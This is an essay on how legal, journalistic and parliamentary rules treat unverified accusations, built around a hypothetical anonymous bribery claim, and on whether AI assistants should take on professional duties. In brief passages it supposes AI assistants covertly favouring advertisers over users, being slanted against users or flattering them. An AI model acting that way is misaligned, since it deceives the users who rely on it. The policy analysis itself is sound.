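The Supreme Court explained recklessness in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), which involved an accusation much like the one against Reyes. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for the US Senate, read a union member's sworn statement on television. The statement falsely implied that a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, had taken money from a union leader. St. Amant had not investigated the charge, and the Louisiana Supreme Court held that this was reckless. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision because the evidence did not show that St. Amant "in fact entertained serious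 doubts" about the accusation. It held that recklessness requires such doubts, even if a reasonable person would have investigated.

The court acknowledged the objection that this test rewards ignorance. A reporter who makes three calls and starts to doubt a story is in more legal danger than one who makes none. The justices accepted this because they feared that a stricter test would stop people from publishing true criticism of officials.

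But a publisher can't win just by claiming to have believed the story. The court gave examples of when a jury could still find recklessness, such as when a story rests wholly on "an unverified anonymous telephone call". An anonymous forum post closely resembles such a call. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the court distinguished deliberately avoiding the truth from merely failing to investigate. The newspaper in that case had printed a witness's accusations against a candidate for judge without interviewing the witness's sister, who had been present, or listening to a recording that the candidate had provided.

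The builder in the Reyes case may be a private person, and private people don't have to meet this test. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may let them recover damages for actual losses if the publisher was merely negligent. The same sentence about a bribe could therefore make a newspaper liable to the builder but not to Reyes. A newspaper that had made no calls would find it hard to show that it had taken reasonable care.

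### When the law protects an accurate report

The most widely accepted exception to the republication rule is the fair report privilege. It protects fair and accurate reports of official proceedings and records, such as trials and council meetings, even if the accusations in them are false, though the details vary by state. Citizens can't supervise courts and governments without knowing what happens there, and reporters could barely cover a trial if they had to prove every witness right. If the rival builder sues Reyes, a newspaper can usually report the accusation in the complaint, as long as it doesn't present it as a finding by the court. The privilege wouldn't cover repeating the forum post.

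A few American courts have gone further and protected neutral reports of accusations made outside official proceedings. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a conservation group's magazine had suggested that scientists who defended the pesticide DDT were "paid to lie". The *New York Times* named the scientists and printed their denials, and several of them sued. A federal appeals court in New York ruled for the newspaper. It held that the press may accurately and neutrally report a serious charge made by a responsible, prominent organization against a public figure, even if the reporter doubts the charge. The reporter loses this protection by endorsing the charge or distorting it.

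The neutral reportage privilege is hard to reconcile with *St. Amant*, under which publishing despite serious doubts is reckless. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the privilege for that reason in *Dickey v. CBS* (1978). Pennsylvania's Supreme Court also refused to adopt it in *Norton v. Glenn* (2004). In that case, a local newspaper had reported a council member's remarks implying that the council president and the mayor were child molesters, along with their denials. Readers had a good reason to know how the council member was behaving, but the newspaper could tell them only by repeating the accusation. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution requires the privilege.

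English law gives more weight to how the publisher behaved. Section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Judges consider all the circumstances and must make allowance for editorial judgment. Checking the claim usually helps, because a publisher who made no enquiries will find it hard to show that the belief was reasonable. But under an exception that resembles *Edwards*, the court must disregard any failure to verify the accusation if the publisher accurately and impartially reported a dispute to which the person suing was a party.

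The defence can also expire. In a 2019 talk, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr said that Arron Banks, a major funder of the Brexit campaign, had lied about his relationship with the Russian government. In *Banks v. Cadwalladr*, the High Court held that section 4 protected the talk until April 2020, when the Electoral Commission accepted investigators' finding that there was no evidence that Banks had broken the law. In 2023 the Court of Appeal found Cadwalladr liable for the talk's continued publication after that date. A publisher who leaves an old accusation online therefore needs to keep up with later findings about it, which is demanding for anyone with a large archive.

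### BuzzFeed and the Steele dossier

In January 2017 BuzzFeed News published 35 pages of reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, about Donald Trump's alleged ties to Russia. It warned readers that the allegations were "unverified, and potentially unverifiable" and identified some of the document's errors. It said it was publishing the full text so that Americans could make up their own minds about claims already circulating at the highest levels of government.

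Ben Smith, BuzzFeed's editor, told staff that there was "serious reason to doubt the allegations" but that readers should see what journalists and officials were already discussing. Margaret Sullivan, then the *Washington Post*'s media columnist, argued that publishing unverified smears had never been acceptable. Critics also doubted that readers could judge claims that BuzzFeed's own reporters had spent weeks failing to confirm. This objection is strong because, although BuzzFeed was candid in its warning about the limits of what it knew, it gave readers no way to learn more.

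On the same day, CNN reported that intelligence chiefs had briefed Trump and President Obama on the allegations, but left out the details because it had not confirmed them. Readers still learned why officials were concerned. Had BuzzFeed done the same, it would not have published the name of Aleksej Gubarev, a technology entrepreneur. The dossier alleged that his companies had helped to hack the Democratic Party's leaders, and BuzzFeed hadn't contacted him before publishing it. After he sued, BuzzFeed apologized for including his name and blacked it out.

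In *Gubarev v. BuzzFeed* (2018), Judge Ursula Ungaro, a federal judge in Florida applying New York law, ruled for BuzzFeed under the fair report privilege. The briefings and an FBI investigation counted as official action. BuzzFeed's article linked to CNN's report on the briefings and reproduced the dossier without changing its meaning. It was enough that officials were looking into the dossier as a whole, even if nobody could show they had examined the passage about Gubarev.

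The warning to readers did not decide the case, and the judge did not find that the accusation was true. Under an actual malice test, the warning might even have hurt BuzzFeed, because the plaintiff could have used it as evidence that the editors had serious doubts. New York's privilege removed that risk because it applies regardless of what the publisher believed. In 2023, after six years of official attention, John Durham, a special counsel who had reviewed the FBI's work, reported that the bureau had not corroborated any of the dossier's substantive allegations.

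### Deadlines for a retraction

Many American states have retraction statutes, which reduce the damages a publisher may have to pay if it corrects a story. California's statute, section 48a of the Civil Code, covers news publications that come out at least once a week, in print or online. A person who wants to sue has 20 days after learning about the false statements to send a written demand identifying them. The publisher then has three weeks to publish a correction about as conspicuous as the original.

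If the publisher promptly corrects the claim, or if the person never sends a proper demand, the person can recover only proven financial losses, such as a lost job or contract. If the publisher refuses, the person can also seek damages for harm to reputation and for distress, and in some cases punitive damages. The statute doesn't require a retraction, but it gives publishers a strong financial reason to correct promptly.

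These deadlines begin before any court has decided whether the story was false. This is useful when an accusation is unproven, because the newspaper has to recheck its evidence as soon as someone objects.

### Editors, and codes without a regulator

All these rules assume that somebody has decided a story is worth publishing. AP's managers have to judge whether anonymous information is vital, and section 4 allows for an editor's judgment. The decision is often difficult. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* asks how reporters can reconcile the presumption of innocence with the news value of an accusation. When a user asks an assistant about Reyes, no editor has considered that question. The user may be a voter, a jealous neighbour or a bored teenager, and their interest doesn't make the accusation newsworthy.

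The company behind the assistant could make some of these decisions in advance. For example, its policy could be to leave out anonymous accusations of crime unless an official body or a reputable newspaper has taken them up. This would lose an editor's judgment of the facts of each case, but the policy would apply to every user, and outsiders could criticize it.

Editors also have less control than they used to over what the public hears. Tom Rosenstiel, a writer on journalism who advised the SPJ committee, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the press is now "more of an annotator over what people have heard elsewhere". That role suits an assistant when the user has already seen the accusation. Explaining that the accusation comes from one anonymous post, and that a search found no support for it, adds information without spreading the rumour much further. The case for annotating is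 weaker when the user has never heard the accusation.

Enforcement is the other weak point. The SPJ can't stop anyone from working as a journalist, and it says the First Amendment prevents its code from being legally enforceable. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's essay still defends the code as a public statement of shared values, which many hundreds of newsrooms have adopted or adapted. In Britain, IPSO's members are bound by contract, but the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) argues that IPSO applies its code too narrowly and does too little to deter serious or repeated misconduct.

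Voluntary rules can still have consequences if an employer adopts them, as AP's do. An AI company could also adopt sourcing rules, test its models against them and let outsiders see the results. The codes aren't limited to traditional reporters. Chris Vaccaro, SPJ's president when its draft code came out, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the code could apply to "everybody creating content". In Britain, Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, the Editors' Code covers everything an IPSO member publishes, whatever tools produced it. That makes the publisher responsible for an AI system's mistakes, but the code doesn't apply to an AI company that never joined IPSO.

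### A reporter reads the post about Reyes

A reporter who follows AP's rules could use the forum post as a tip but couldn't quote it. The reporter would try to identify the poster, ask how they knew about the payment, look for documents and a second source, and call both Reyes and the builder. If all this turned up nothing, there would usually be no story. The rules don't encourage a newspaper to print the accusation with an account of its failed search. Newsroom practice therefore favours silence over the fuller report when a user asks an assistant a general question about Reyes.

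If the former bookkeeper showed the reporter a record of the cash withdrawal, and a second person independently confirmed what it was for, AP could publish without naming either of them. The story would explain how they knew and why they feared being named, and would include Reyes's answer. It might still not prove a bribe, but readers would have much more to judge the claim by than a username and a date.

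An official inquiry would also make the accusation reportable. If the council voted in public to investigate Reyes, the newspaper could cover the vote under the fair report privilege and say that nobody had yet produced evidence. An assistant could then cite the council's minutes instead of the forum. If the inquiry closed without finding anything, the newspaper should add that to its online story, and the assistant should include it in any answer that mentions the inquiry.

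If Reyes lived in California and the newspaper had printed the accusation based only on the post, Reyes would have 20 days after learning of it to demand a correction. The newspaper would struggle to justify refusing, because its only source would be the kind the Supreme Court warned about in *St. Amant*. Reyes would probably never demand a correction to an assistant's private answer, because Reyes wouldn't see it.

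## What legislators owe when they repeat allegations

If a member of Congress read the forum post about Reyes aloud in the House of Representatives, Reyes couldn't sue for libel, even if the member knew the accusation was false. Lawyers have a similar immunity in court, but judges can punish them for filing claims they haven't checked. Legislators can usually repeat an accusation in debate without checking it. They owe their remaining duties mainly to their own chamber, and the people they accuse have little say in whether anyone enforces those duties.

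### Immunity inside the chamber

Article 9 of the English Bill of Rights 1689 bars courts from questioning what members say in parliamentary debates and proceedings. Parliament passed it after a long struggle with monarchs who had used the courts to intimidate their critics. Charles I jailed Sir John Eliot in 1629 for his conduct in the House of Commons, and Eliot died in the Tower of London three years later.

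The drafters of the US Constitution borrowed from British parliamentary privilege for the Speech or Debate Clause, under which members of Congress may not "be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either house. Parliament is Britain's supreme authority, while Congress shares power with the president and the courts, so the Supreme Court describes the American privilege as protecting legislators' independence rather than their supremacy. The Clause also spares legislators the burden of defending lawsuits, which a rich target could otherwise use to wear down a critic even with no chance of winning.

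According to the Heritage Foundation's *Speech and Debate Clause*, the immunity extends beyond speeches to votes, committee hearings and committee reports, and even to reading stolen classified papers into a subcommittee's record. Senator Mike Gravel did this in 1971 with the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held that the Clause protected the reading, but not his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers.

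### Senator Proxmire's press release

Senator William Proxmire gave a monthly "Golden Fleece" award for what he saw as wasteful government spending. In April 1975 he gave it to three federal agencies that had funded Ronald Hutchinson, a scientist who looked for objective signs of aggression in animals, such as jaw clenching. In his speech, Proxmire claimed that Hutchinson had "made a fortune from his monkeys". His office sent the text to 275 members of the news media, and a newsletter later repeated the main points to about 100,000 people. Before the release went out, an aide had phoned Hutchinson, who objected that the summary of his research was inaccurate and incomplete, but the aide thought it was fair.

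Hutchinson sued, and in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court held that a speech in the Senate would be "wholly immune" but that the press release and newsletters were not. Proxmire had argued that a press release was the best way to reach other senators, since few read the official record of their debates, and that legislators have a duty to inform the public. The justices agreed that informing the public is valuable but held that it isn't part of making laws. They relied on the rule that a member who republishes a defamatory speech outside the chamber is liable like anyone else. An English court had applied that rule to Lord Abingdon in 1794 for publishing a speech he had made in the House of Lords.

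The Supreme Court also held that Hutchinson was not a public figure and so didn't have to prove actual malice. Proxmire couldn't turn an obscure scientist into a public figure by attacking him.

Quoting an earlier case, the court acknowledged that the immunity that remained under the Clause had let "reckless men" slander and even destroy others with impunity, and said the framers had consciously chosen to allow this. It found no sign that they had made the same choice for statements sent out by mail or broadcast.

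Even a brief comment outside the chamber can expose a legislator to liability. In the New Zealand case *Buchanan v. Jennings* (2004), judges held a member of parliament liable for telling a reporter that he "did not resile" from an accusation he had made in the chamber. Parliament later changed the law to protect such comments.

### What ministers and MPs owe Parliament

Courts can't question what a minister tells the Commons, so Parliament and the government have to police it themselves. Britain's Ministerial Code requires ministers to give Parliament accurate and truthful information and to correct any inadvertent error at the earliest opportunity. Ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament should offer to resign, although the Institute for Government, a London think tank, points out that nobody can make them. The code doesn't bind ordinary MPs. Like the rules against lawyers knowingly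 making false statements, the resignation rule doesn't cover a minister who repeats a claim without knowing whether it is true.

Ministers correct the official record under a system that MPs approved in 2007. The House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record* traces the system to a plan for a dedicated corrections page in Hansard, the report of parliamentary debates. In October 2023 MPs agreed to open the system to every member. In April 2024 the Speaker announced that a footnote would mark each correction in print and that online links would lead to the original words (Hansard, 2024). In a typical case from Hansard's *Written Corrections* (2026), the minister Darren Jones corrected a passage about legislation against disgraced peers one day after speaking.

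MPs do not have to use the system, however. According to Hansard, one of its supporters said in the 2023 debate that parliamentary privilege prevented it from compelling them to do so. The fact-checking charity Full Fact had asked for more in *Correcting the record* (2023), including new ways to hold MPs to account when they fail to correct false or misleading claims.

The Speaker, who chairs debates, won't settle disputes about facts. Lindsay Hoyle, the current Speaker, has said the Speaker "cannot be dragged into arguments about whether a statement is accurate". MPs also mustn't call each other liars in ordinary debate. In 2021 the deputy chairing the debate ordered Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, to leave the chamber for saying that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had lied.

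In serious cases, the Commons can punish contempt, meaning conduct that obstructs its work. Contempt includes misleading the House intentionally or recklessly, so it covers more than "knowingly" misleading it. The House can suspend or expel a member, but a majority must vote to refer the case to the Privileges Committee and vote again to impose a punishment.

That gives a governing party a great deal of protection. In April 2026 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, proposed an inquiry into Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Her motion, in Hansard's *Referral of Prime Minister to Committee of Privileges* (2026), cited his assurances that "full due process" was followed in making Peter Mandelson ambassador to the United States, and his account of what a civil servant, Sir Olly Robbins, had said about pressure over the appointment. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records that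 another Conservative had already challenged Starmer's quotation of Robbins. MPs rejected the motion by 335 votes to 223, with most Labour MPs supporting Starmer, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Vote Down Tory Bid To Refer PM To Privileges Committee* (2026).

### Boris Johnson's assurances

The fullest ruling on a politician who passed on other people's claims came from an inquiry into Boris Johnson. In late 2021 the press reported that staff at 10 Downing Street had held parties during the Covid restrictions. Johnson told the Commons on 1 December that "all guidance was followed completely in No. 10". A week later he told MPs several times that he had been repeatedly assured that no rules had been broken. This was true in a narrow sense, because people had told him so.

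The House of Commons Committee of Privileges (2023), four of whose seven members were from Johnson's own party, traced these assurances in *Matter referred on 21 April 2022*. It could be certain of only two sources: Jack Doyle, Johnson's communications director at the time, and James Slack, a former one. Both had been at the gathering on 18 December 2020. Doyle's assurance matched a line the press office had written in a hurry for the *Daily Mirror*, and he later said his team couldn't have investigated the newspaper's allegations in the time it had.

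The assurances were also much narrower than they sounded. They covered only one gathering, and only the legally binding rules, not the official guidance on matters such as social distancing. Johnson's principal private secretary, Martin Reynolds, had questioned whether it was realistic to say that all guidance had been followed. Johnson agreed to drop that claim, then made it again in the chamber.

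Johnson argued that it was reasonable to ask the people who had been there. The committee replied that neither of the men he asked was qualified to judge whether the gathering was legal. It was fairly lenient about 1 December, when Johnson had had only an evening to find out, though it noted that he could have told MPs he was having the matter looked into. By 8 December he had had another week to consult government lawyers or senior civil servants, but had not. Similarly, under Rule 11, how much checking a court expects of a lawyer depends on the time available.

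The committee concluded that MPs would have taken "repeatedly assured" to mean that the assurances were comprehensive and carried great weight, so Johnson had misled them. An attribution can therefore mislead even if somebody did make the claim. An assistant would mislead a voter in the same way if it said that "several sources" accuse Reyes when five accounts have copied one post.

The committee based its finding that Johnson *deliberately* misled the House on his personal knowledge of gatherings that broke the rules or guidance, as well as on his reliance on unchecked assurances. It held that this knowledge, together with his repeated failure to investigate, amounted to deliberately closing his mind, or at least to recklessness. It did not decide what should happen to a minister who has no firsthand knowledge and trusts a careless adviser. Johnson maintained that he had spoken in good faith.

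In May 2022 Johnson told MPs he wanted to correct the record, but he still insisted that the rules and guidance had been followed at staff farewells while he was present. The committee found that this misled the House again. Johnson had resigned as an MP by the time the committee reported, but it said he would otherwise have deserved a 90-day suspension, partly for attacking the committee itself. The Commons approved the report by 354 votes to 7.

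### Congress and the Epstein names

The Speech or Debate Clause bars questioning only in "any other Place", so the House and Senate can still discipline their own members. Each can punish disorderly behaviour and expel a member by a two-thirds vote. The House's code of conduct requires members to behave in a way that reflects "creditably" on the House. Neither chamber has a close equivalent of the British duty to correct errors at the earliest opportunity.

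These broad standards depend heavily on party politics. In June 2023 the House censured Adam Schiff, a Democrat, partly for repeating allegations from the Steele dossier at a committee hearing in 2017. The resolution passed 213 to 209, and no Democrat voted for it.

In February 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, read out on the House floor the names of six men that the Justice Department had blacked out in its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. NOTUS's *Khanna Names Six ‘Wealthy, Powerful Men’* reports that Khanna described the men as "likely incriminated". But CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files* found that the documents he referred to didn't appear to directly implicate any of them in a crime. Four of the names came from an unexplained list of 20. The department later said some of the men were random people chosen years earlier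 for an FBI lineup.

Within days Khanna conceded that four of the six had no link to Epstein, according to Briefly's *U.S. Rep. Ro Khanna walks back four of six names*, which draws on the Bay Area News Group's reporting. He blamed the Justice Department for unredacting the names without explaining the list. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, replied that Khanna should have come to the department before going to X and the House floor. Khanna's complaint is fair, because the department had unredacted the names only the night before the speech. But he could have asked what the list was and waited for an answer, since the claim was unverified and took less than a week to settle. The Speech or Debate Clause prevents the men from suing over the speech, though it wouldn't protect a post on X.

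### New laws on political deception

Wales has started to make some political lying a crime. Under section 24 of the *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act 2026*, ministers must ban false or misleading statements of fact that people make before or during an election to affect who wins. They can choose whether to include statements that are misleading but not false, and whether to limit the ban to people who speak knowingly or recklessly. Gwawr and Deans, in *Law to make it illegal to lie in Welsh elections passed*, report that the ban can't take effect before 2030 and that critics worry about its effect on free speech.

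The ban won't cover everything politicians say once in office, as the Caerphilly Observer noted before the bill passed. The Act adds a different penalty for sitting members. If the standards committee recommends a recall poll and the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, agrees, voters can decide whether to remove the member.

A ban on false statements does little about an accusation that nobody can disprove, because a prosecutor has to show that it is false. Britain's Representation of the People Act 1983 at least gives people a reason to check their claims. It forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, but excuses anyone who believed the statement on reasonable grounds. In 2010 judges cancelled Phil Woolas's election to the Commons because he had made false claims about an opponent.

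### Exposure and its victims

The usual defence of privilege is that it brings hidden wrongdoing to light. Gravel's reading of the Pentagon Papers is a good example, since a private citizen who did the same might have gone to prison. Legislators also hear from constituents who couldn't afford to defend a libel suit. If members had to prove every claim in court, they would probably keep quiet about some true ones.

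Legislators who repeat allegations can seriously harm the people they accuse. In *A v. United Kingdom* (2002), an MP had used a Commons debate on housing to repeat neighbours' complaints about a woman, giving her name and address. She said the MP had never contacted her or tried to verify the complaints. Newspapers repeated them, she received racist hate mail and threats, and she had to move. The European Court of Human Rights still upheld the MP's immunity. It noted that she could ask another MP to seek a retraction, which is a weak remedy for someone who has had to leave her home.

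The defence is much stronger for Gravel than for the housing debate, because Gravel had documents that the public couldn't see. A legislator who reads out a rumour from a public forum gives it a bigger audience and more authority without revealing anything new. Repeating it might be justified if a committee then summons witnesses and demands records, as a court can. Otherwise, the member could usually raise the problem without naming anyone.

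Australia has reduced the harm without allowing lawsuits. Since 1988, people whom senators criticize by name have been able to apply to have a reply printed in the Senate's official record. A committee considers each request but doesn't judge who is right. This suits unverifiable claims because the accused can answer without having to prove a negative.

### What an assistant would have to share with a legislator

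*Hutchinson* would make it hard for an AI company to claim a legislator's immunity. The Supreme Court protected debate among legislators but not their efforts to inform the public, and an assistant informs the public when it answers a voter's question about Reyes. An assistant that drafts a senator's speech comes closer to qualifying, because the Court has extended the Speech or Debate Clause to aides who help with legislative work, though that protection exists for the senator's sake.

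Legislators need independence because voters elected them to challenge the government. Voters can remove them, and because they speak in public, colleagues can reply the same day. No one elected the AI assistant, and its user may be the only person who sees its answer. The comparison between assistants and legislators would be more convincing if assistants' claims about people went on a public record where those people could find them and reply. Even then, someone would need the power to punish an assistant's maker for reckless claims.

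Part of the argument for privilege applies to AI companies, because powerful people could use lawsuits to make them suppress true criticism, much as monarchs once used prosecutions against legislators. But the actual malice rule already protects American publishers from many such lawsuits without excusing deliberate lies.

### A politician repeats the claim about Reyes

If a member of Congress reads the forum post aloud during a debate on federal building grants, neither Reyes nor the builder can sue. If the member puts the same words in a newsletter, both can sue the member, just as they could sue a newspaper that printed them.

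In the Commons, a minister who read out the post would be equally safe from a lawsuit. But if the minister told MPs, "I have been assured that Reyes took the money," when an aide had merely seen the post, the minister would struggle to deny misleading the House after the Johnson inquiry. If the poster later admitted inventing the story, the minister would have to correct the record, while an ordinary MP could choose whether to do so. If nobody ever established whether the story was true, neither would have anything to correct.

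Reyes's colleagues on the council have less freedom, at least in England, where councillors have only a qualified privilege at meetings. In *Horrocks v. Lowe* (1974), Britain's highest court protected a councillor who had accused another of misleading colleagues, because he honestly believed the accusation. A councillor who read out the post without caring whether it was true would lose that protection. American states differ in how much they protect local councillors.

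Once a politician has read an accusation from an anonymous forum post into an official record, an assistant can cite the record instead of the post. The record looks more respectable, but the only evidence is still that one post. A candid assistant would tell the user that the politician was relying on the post.

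## The case for holding AI assistants to professional duties

A lawyer, a reporter and a member of Congress would each treat the forum post about Reyes differently. Anyone who wants assistants to inherit professional duties therefore has to choose among these rules:

| Duty | Lawyers | Journalists | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candor | May not knowingly make a false statement to a court, or a materially false one to others. If the other side is absent from a hearing, must also tell the judge the facts that hurt the client. | Must not mislead readers, and must distinguish conjecture from fact. | British ministers must give Parliament accurate information, and MPs must not mislead the Commons deliberately or recklessly. Congress has only broad standards of conduct. |
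| Sourcing | Must make a reasonable inquiry before signing a court paper. May file a claim that still lacks evidence if the paper labels it and support will probably turn up. | Should verify claims, identify sources and seek a response from the person they accuse. AP bans quoting social media posts by people its reporters can't identify. | Can repeat almost anything in debate without checking it. A minister who cites assurances must not exaggerate them. |
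| Retraction | Must correct their own material false statements to a court, and stop pressing claims they have had a fair chance to support and couldn't. | Must correct errors promptly, and should update old stories. | British ministers must correct errors at the earliest opportunity, while other MPs may choose to. Congress has no close equivalent. |

The lawyer couldn't file a complaint based on the post alone, and an AP reporter couldn't quote it, but the member of Congress could read it aloud without checking it. Telling an assistant to behave "like a professional" is therefore too vague unless the instruction specifies which profession. AI companies also have good reason to prefer the most lenient rule. A company could offer to follow Rule 4.1, which forbids only knowing falsehoods, and then argue that a language model doesn't know anything.

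It makes more sense to ask whether the reason for each rule applies to an assistant. By that test, an assistant isn't entitled to a legislator's freedom, but it should follow the lawyers' rule for one-sided hearings, because Reyes can't join the chat.

Choosing between the legal and newsroom rules on sourcing is harder. If the builder's former bookkeeper came forward, a lawyer could file an accusation, labelled as such, based on that evidence, while AP would normally want a second source. AP's rule seems to fit an AI assistant better, because a chat has no later stage, as a lawsuit does, in which the bookkeeper's story can be tested.

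### Reliance and experience

People consult AI assistants, as they do doctors and lawyers, about things they don't know, and they often can't judge the answer. Daniel Solove, a law professor, makes this argument about medicine on the website of his training company, TeachPrivacy. He quotes another law professor, Nita Farahany: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Farahany adds that tens of millions of daily users already treat such a product as a health adviser, despite disclaimers that it isn't one.

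Solove doesn't measure how far users defer to the answers, and someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may still see a doctor. The argument is stronger when it rests on the difficulty of checking. A user who asks about Reyes sees only a few sentences. If the assistant ran a search, its input may have included the poster's username, the date and many pages that never mention a bribe. Neither the user nor the assistant can verify the payment, but the assistant is much better placed to judge how weak the evidence is. It loses this advantage if the accusation came from training text, because then it can't trace the accusation either.

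Professional rules also address problems that a newcomer might not foresee. Someone writing a rule for assistants from scratch might ban all unproven accusations, whereas Rule 11 allows some unproven claims if they are labelled as such. They might also judge an AI company by what its model "believed", but that test would face the objection raised against *St. Amant*, that it rewards ignorance.

These professional duties developed in settings with opponents, judges and editors, so their success there is weak evidence that they would work in a private chat.

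### Companies that owe users loyalty

A fiduciary must act in another person's interests because that person has to trust them. Doctors are fiduciaries to their patients, and lawyers to their clients. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that conversational agents should meet a similar standard. It notes that a chatbot could currently favour an advertiser over its user without the user finding out.

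Under Erickson's proposal, an assistant would act in good faith for the user, protect their private information and disclose conflicts of interest. If a platform had taken money from payday lenders, it would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans. If a user asked Grok about Elon Musk, it could tell them that it belongs to his company and is unlikely to be neutral. A good adviser would also admit doubt on complex questions and gently challenge the user's impulses. The proposal covers much of the duty of candor but sets no rule for tracing a claim to its source or withdrawing it later.

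Erickson places the duty on the companies that design and deploy the agents, which avoids the question of how software could owe anyone a duty. For Erickson, the duty arises because companies give their products human-like manners that suggest understanding and competence. This is an odd basis for a duty about accusations, because a company could weaken its obligations by making its assistant sound more like a search engine, even though users might trust a terse answer about Reyes just as much as a friendly one.

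Solove reaches a similar conclusion on TeachPrivacy. He argues that companies gain power over people by gathering huge amounts of their personal data, and that fiduciary law exists to restrain such power. The duties would include loyalty, confidentiality, disclosure and honesty, and would also apply to government agencies, schools and hospitals. Solove traces the idea of an "information fiduciary" to Ian Kerr, who wrote about online service providers in 2001, then to his own 2004 book and to the law professor Jack Balkin, who took it up in 2016.

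Treating AI companies as fiduciaries would have some legal advantages. Courts have no fixed list of fiduciary relationships, so a judge could in principle recognize a new one without legislation. The First Amendment would be an obstacle to any rule about how chatbots describe people, but Balkin argues that it permits "somewhat greater regulation" of information fiduciaries than of others. Solove notes that outsiders can be liable for causing a breach. In *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), an insurance company was liable for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence. If AI companies were fiduciaries, a developer who got an AI company to slant its chatbot's answers against users might face a similar claim.

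Loyalty to the user is an awkward basis for protecting Reyes, however. If a jealous neighbour wants every rumour about Reyes, a loyal adviser might supply them all, carefully noting how weak the evidence is for each. Erickson only briefly considers people other than the user, suggesting that an agent might weigh whether a harm falls on the user alone or on others too.

Solove's version does not seem to include Reyes, because a court decision he quotes describes a fiduciary relationship as founded on one person's trust in another, and Reyes never trusted the AI company with anything. Solove does describe duties to people whose information a company collects and uses, and Reyes's name may well be in the training text. But if the company owed loyalty to both Reyes and the neighbour, it would have the kind of conflict that fiduciary law tries to prevent.

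### Licences for engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a 2025 law review article, Sharma proposes putting the duty on individual engineers. Sharma argues that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI well on their own, and that lawsuits against technology companies have had little success. Sharma would therefore let only licensed engineers build commercial AI products. They would have to complete some standardized training, prove their competence and follow mandatory technical and ethical standards. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

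Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI during the Covid pandemic. Developers built hundreds of tools within months, some in four weeks or less. One review that Sharma cites examined 62 models for diagnosing Covid or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals were already using such tools. In a licensed profession, basic errors in a life-or-death product would count as malpractice. An engineer who could lose a licence would also have a stronger reason to refuse a manager who demanded a shortcut.

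No engineer decides to repeat the accusation against Reyes, so a licence would have to govern earlier choices, such as how an assistant's memory shortens what users tell it. In Kwon's experiments, the shortened notes often lost the words that mark a claim as hearsay. A licensing board could require engineers to test for this before release and treat skipping the test as malpractice. Sharma also wants professional status to bring a duty to third parties, which would help Reyes more than a duty of loyalty to the user.

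Bryan Choi, a law professor who has considered malpractice liability for software engineers, doubts that a professional standard suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that the lack of standards is the very reason to create a profession, which would force engineers to develop some. The reply is fairly convincing for medical tools, because researchers can compare a tool's diagnoses with what patients turned out to have. It is less convincing for unverifiable accusations, because lawyers and journalists have had decades to agree on how to handle them and still follow different rules.

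Licensing has other drawbacks. Many people contribute to an assistant, so a board might struggle to decide whose mistake put an accusation into an answer. Professions can also use licences to keep out competitors, a risk that Sharma recognizes and tries to counter.

### What AI companies have already promised

Some AI companies publish rules of conduct for their models. The best known is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company rewrote on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five core values that should help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

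Two of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec come close to professional duties. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The other, care, includes "following relevant social and professional norms" and doing work that people can rely on. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear, which matters if the user already dislikes Reyes and hopes for confirmation.

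OpenAI has thus accepted part of the case for professional duties, at least as an aim. But the word "relevant" leaves open which profession's norms apply. The model can follow lawyers' norms when a user wants help drafting a lawsuit and journalists' norms when a user wants a news story, but an ordinary question about Reyes belongs to neither profession.

OpenAI has also promised something like loyalty. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), which explains the Spec's purpose, OpenAI said it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. It also promised never to use system messages, the background instructions a model receives, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

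Unlike a fiduciary, OpenAI can change its commitments whenever it likes by revising its Spec. Those commitments also haven't always covered other companies' products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by the new version, encouraged outside developers to follow principles on matters such as transparency but didn't require them to, so a voter who asked about Reyes through another company's app might have had less protection.

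Constantin reports that most of the current rules are also defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A caveat does little for Reyes if the user can switch it off. Professional duties are often stricter. For example, a client cannot waive a lawyer's duty of candor to a court.

The fullest criticism of the new Model Spec comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He considers the earlier version solid and the new one similar. He likes all five values but points out that they are "frequently in conflict". He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

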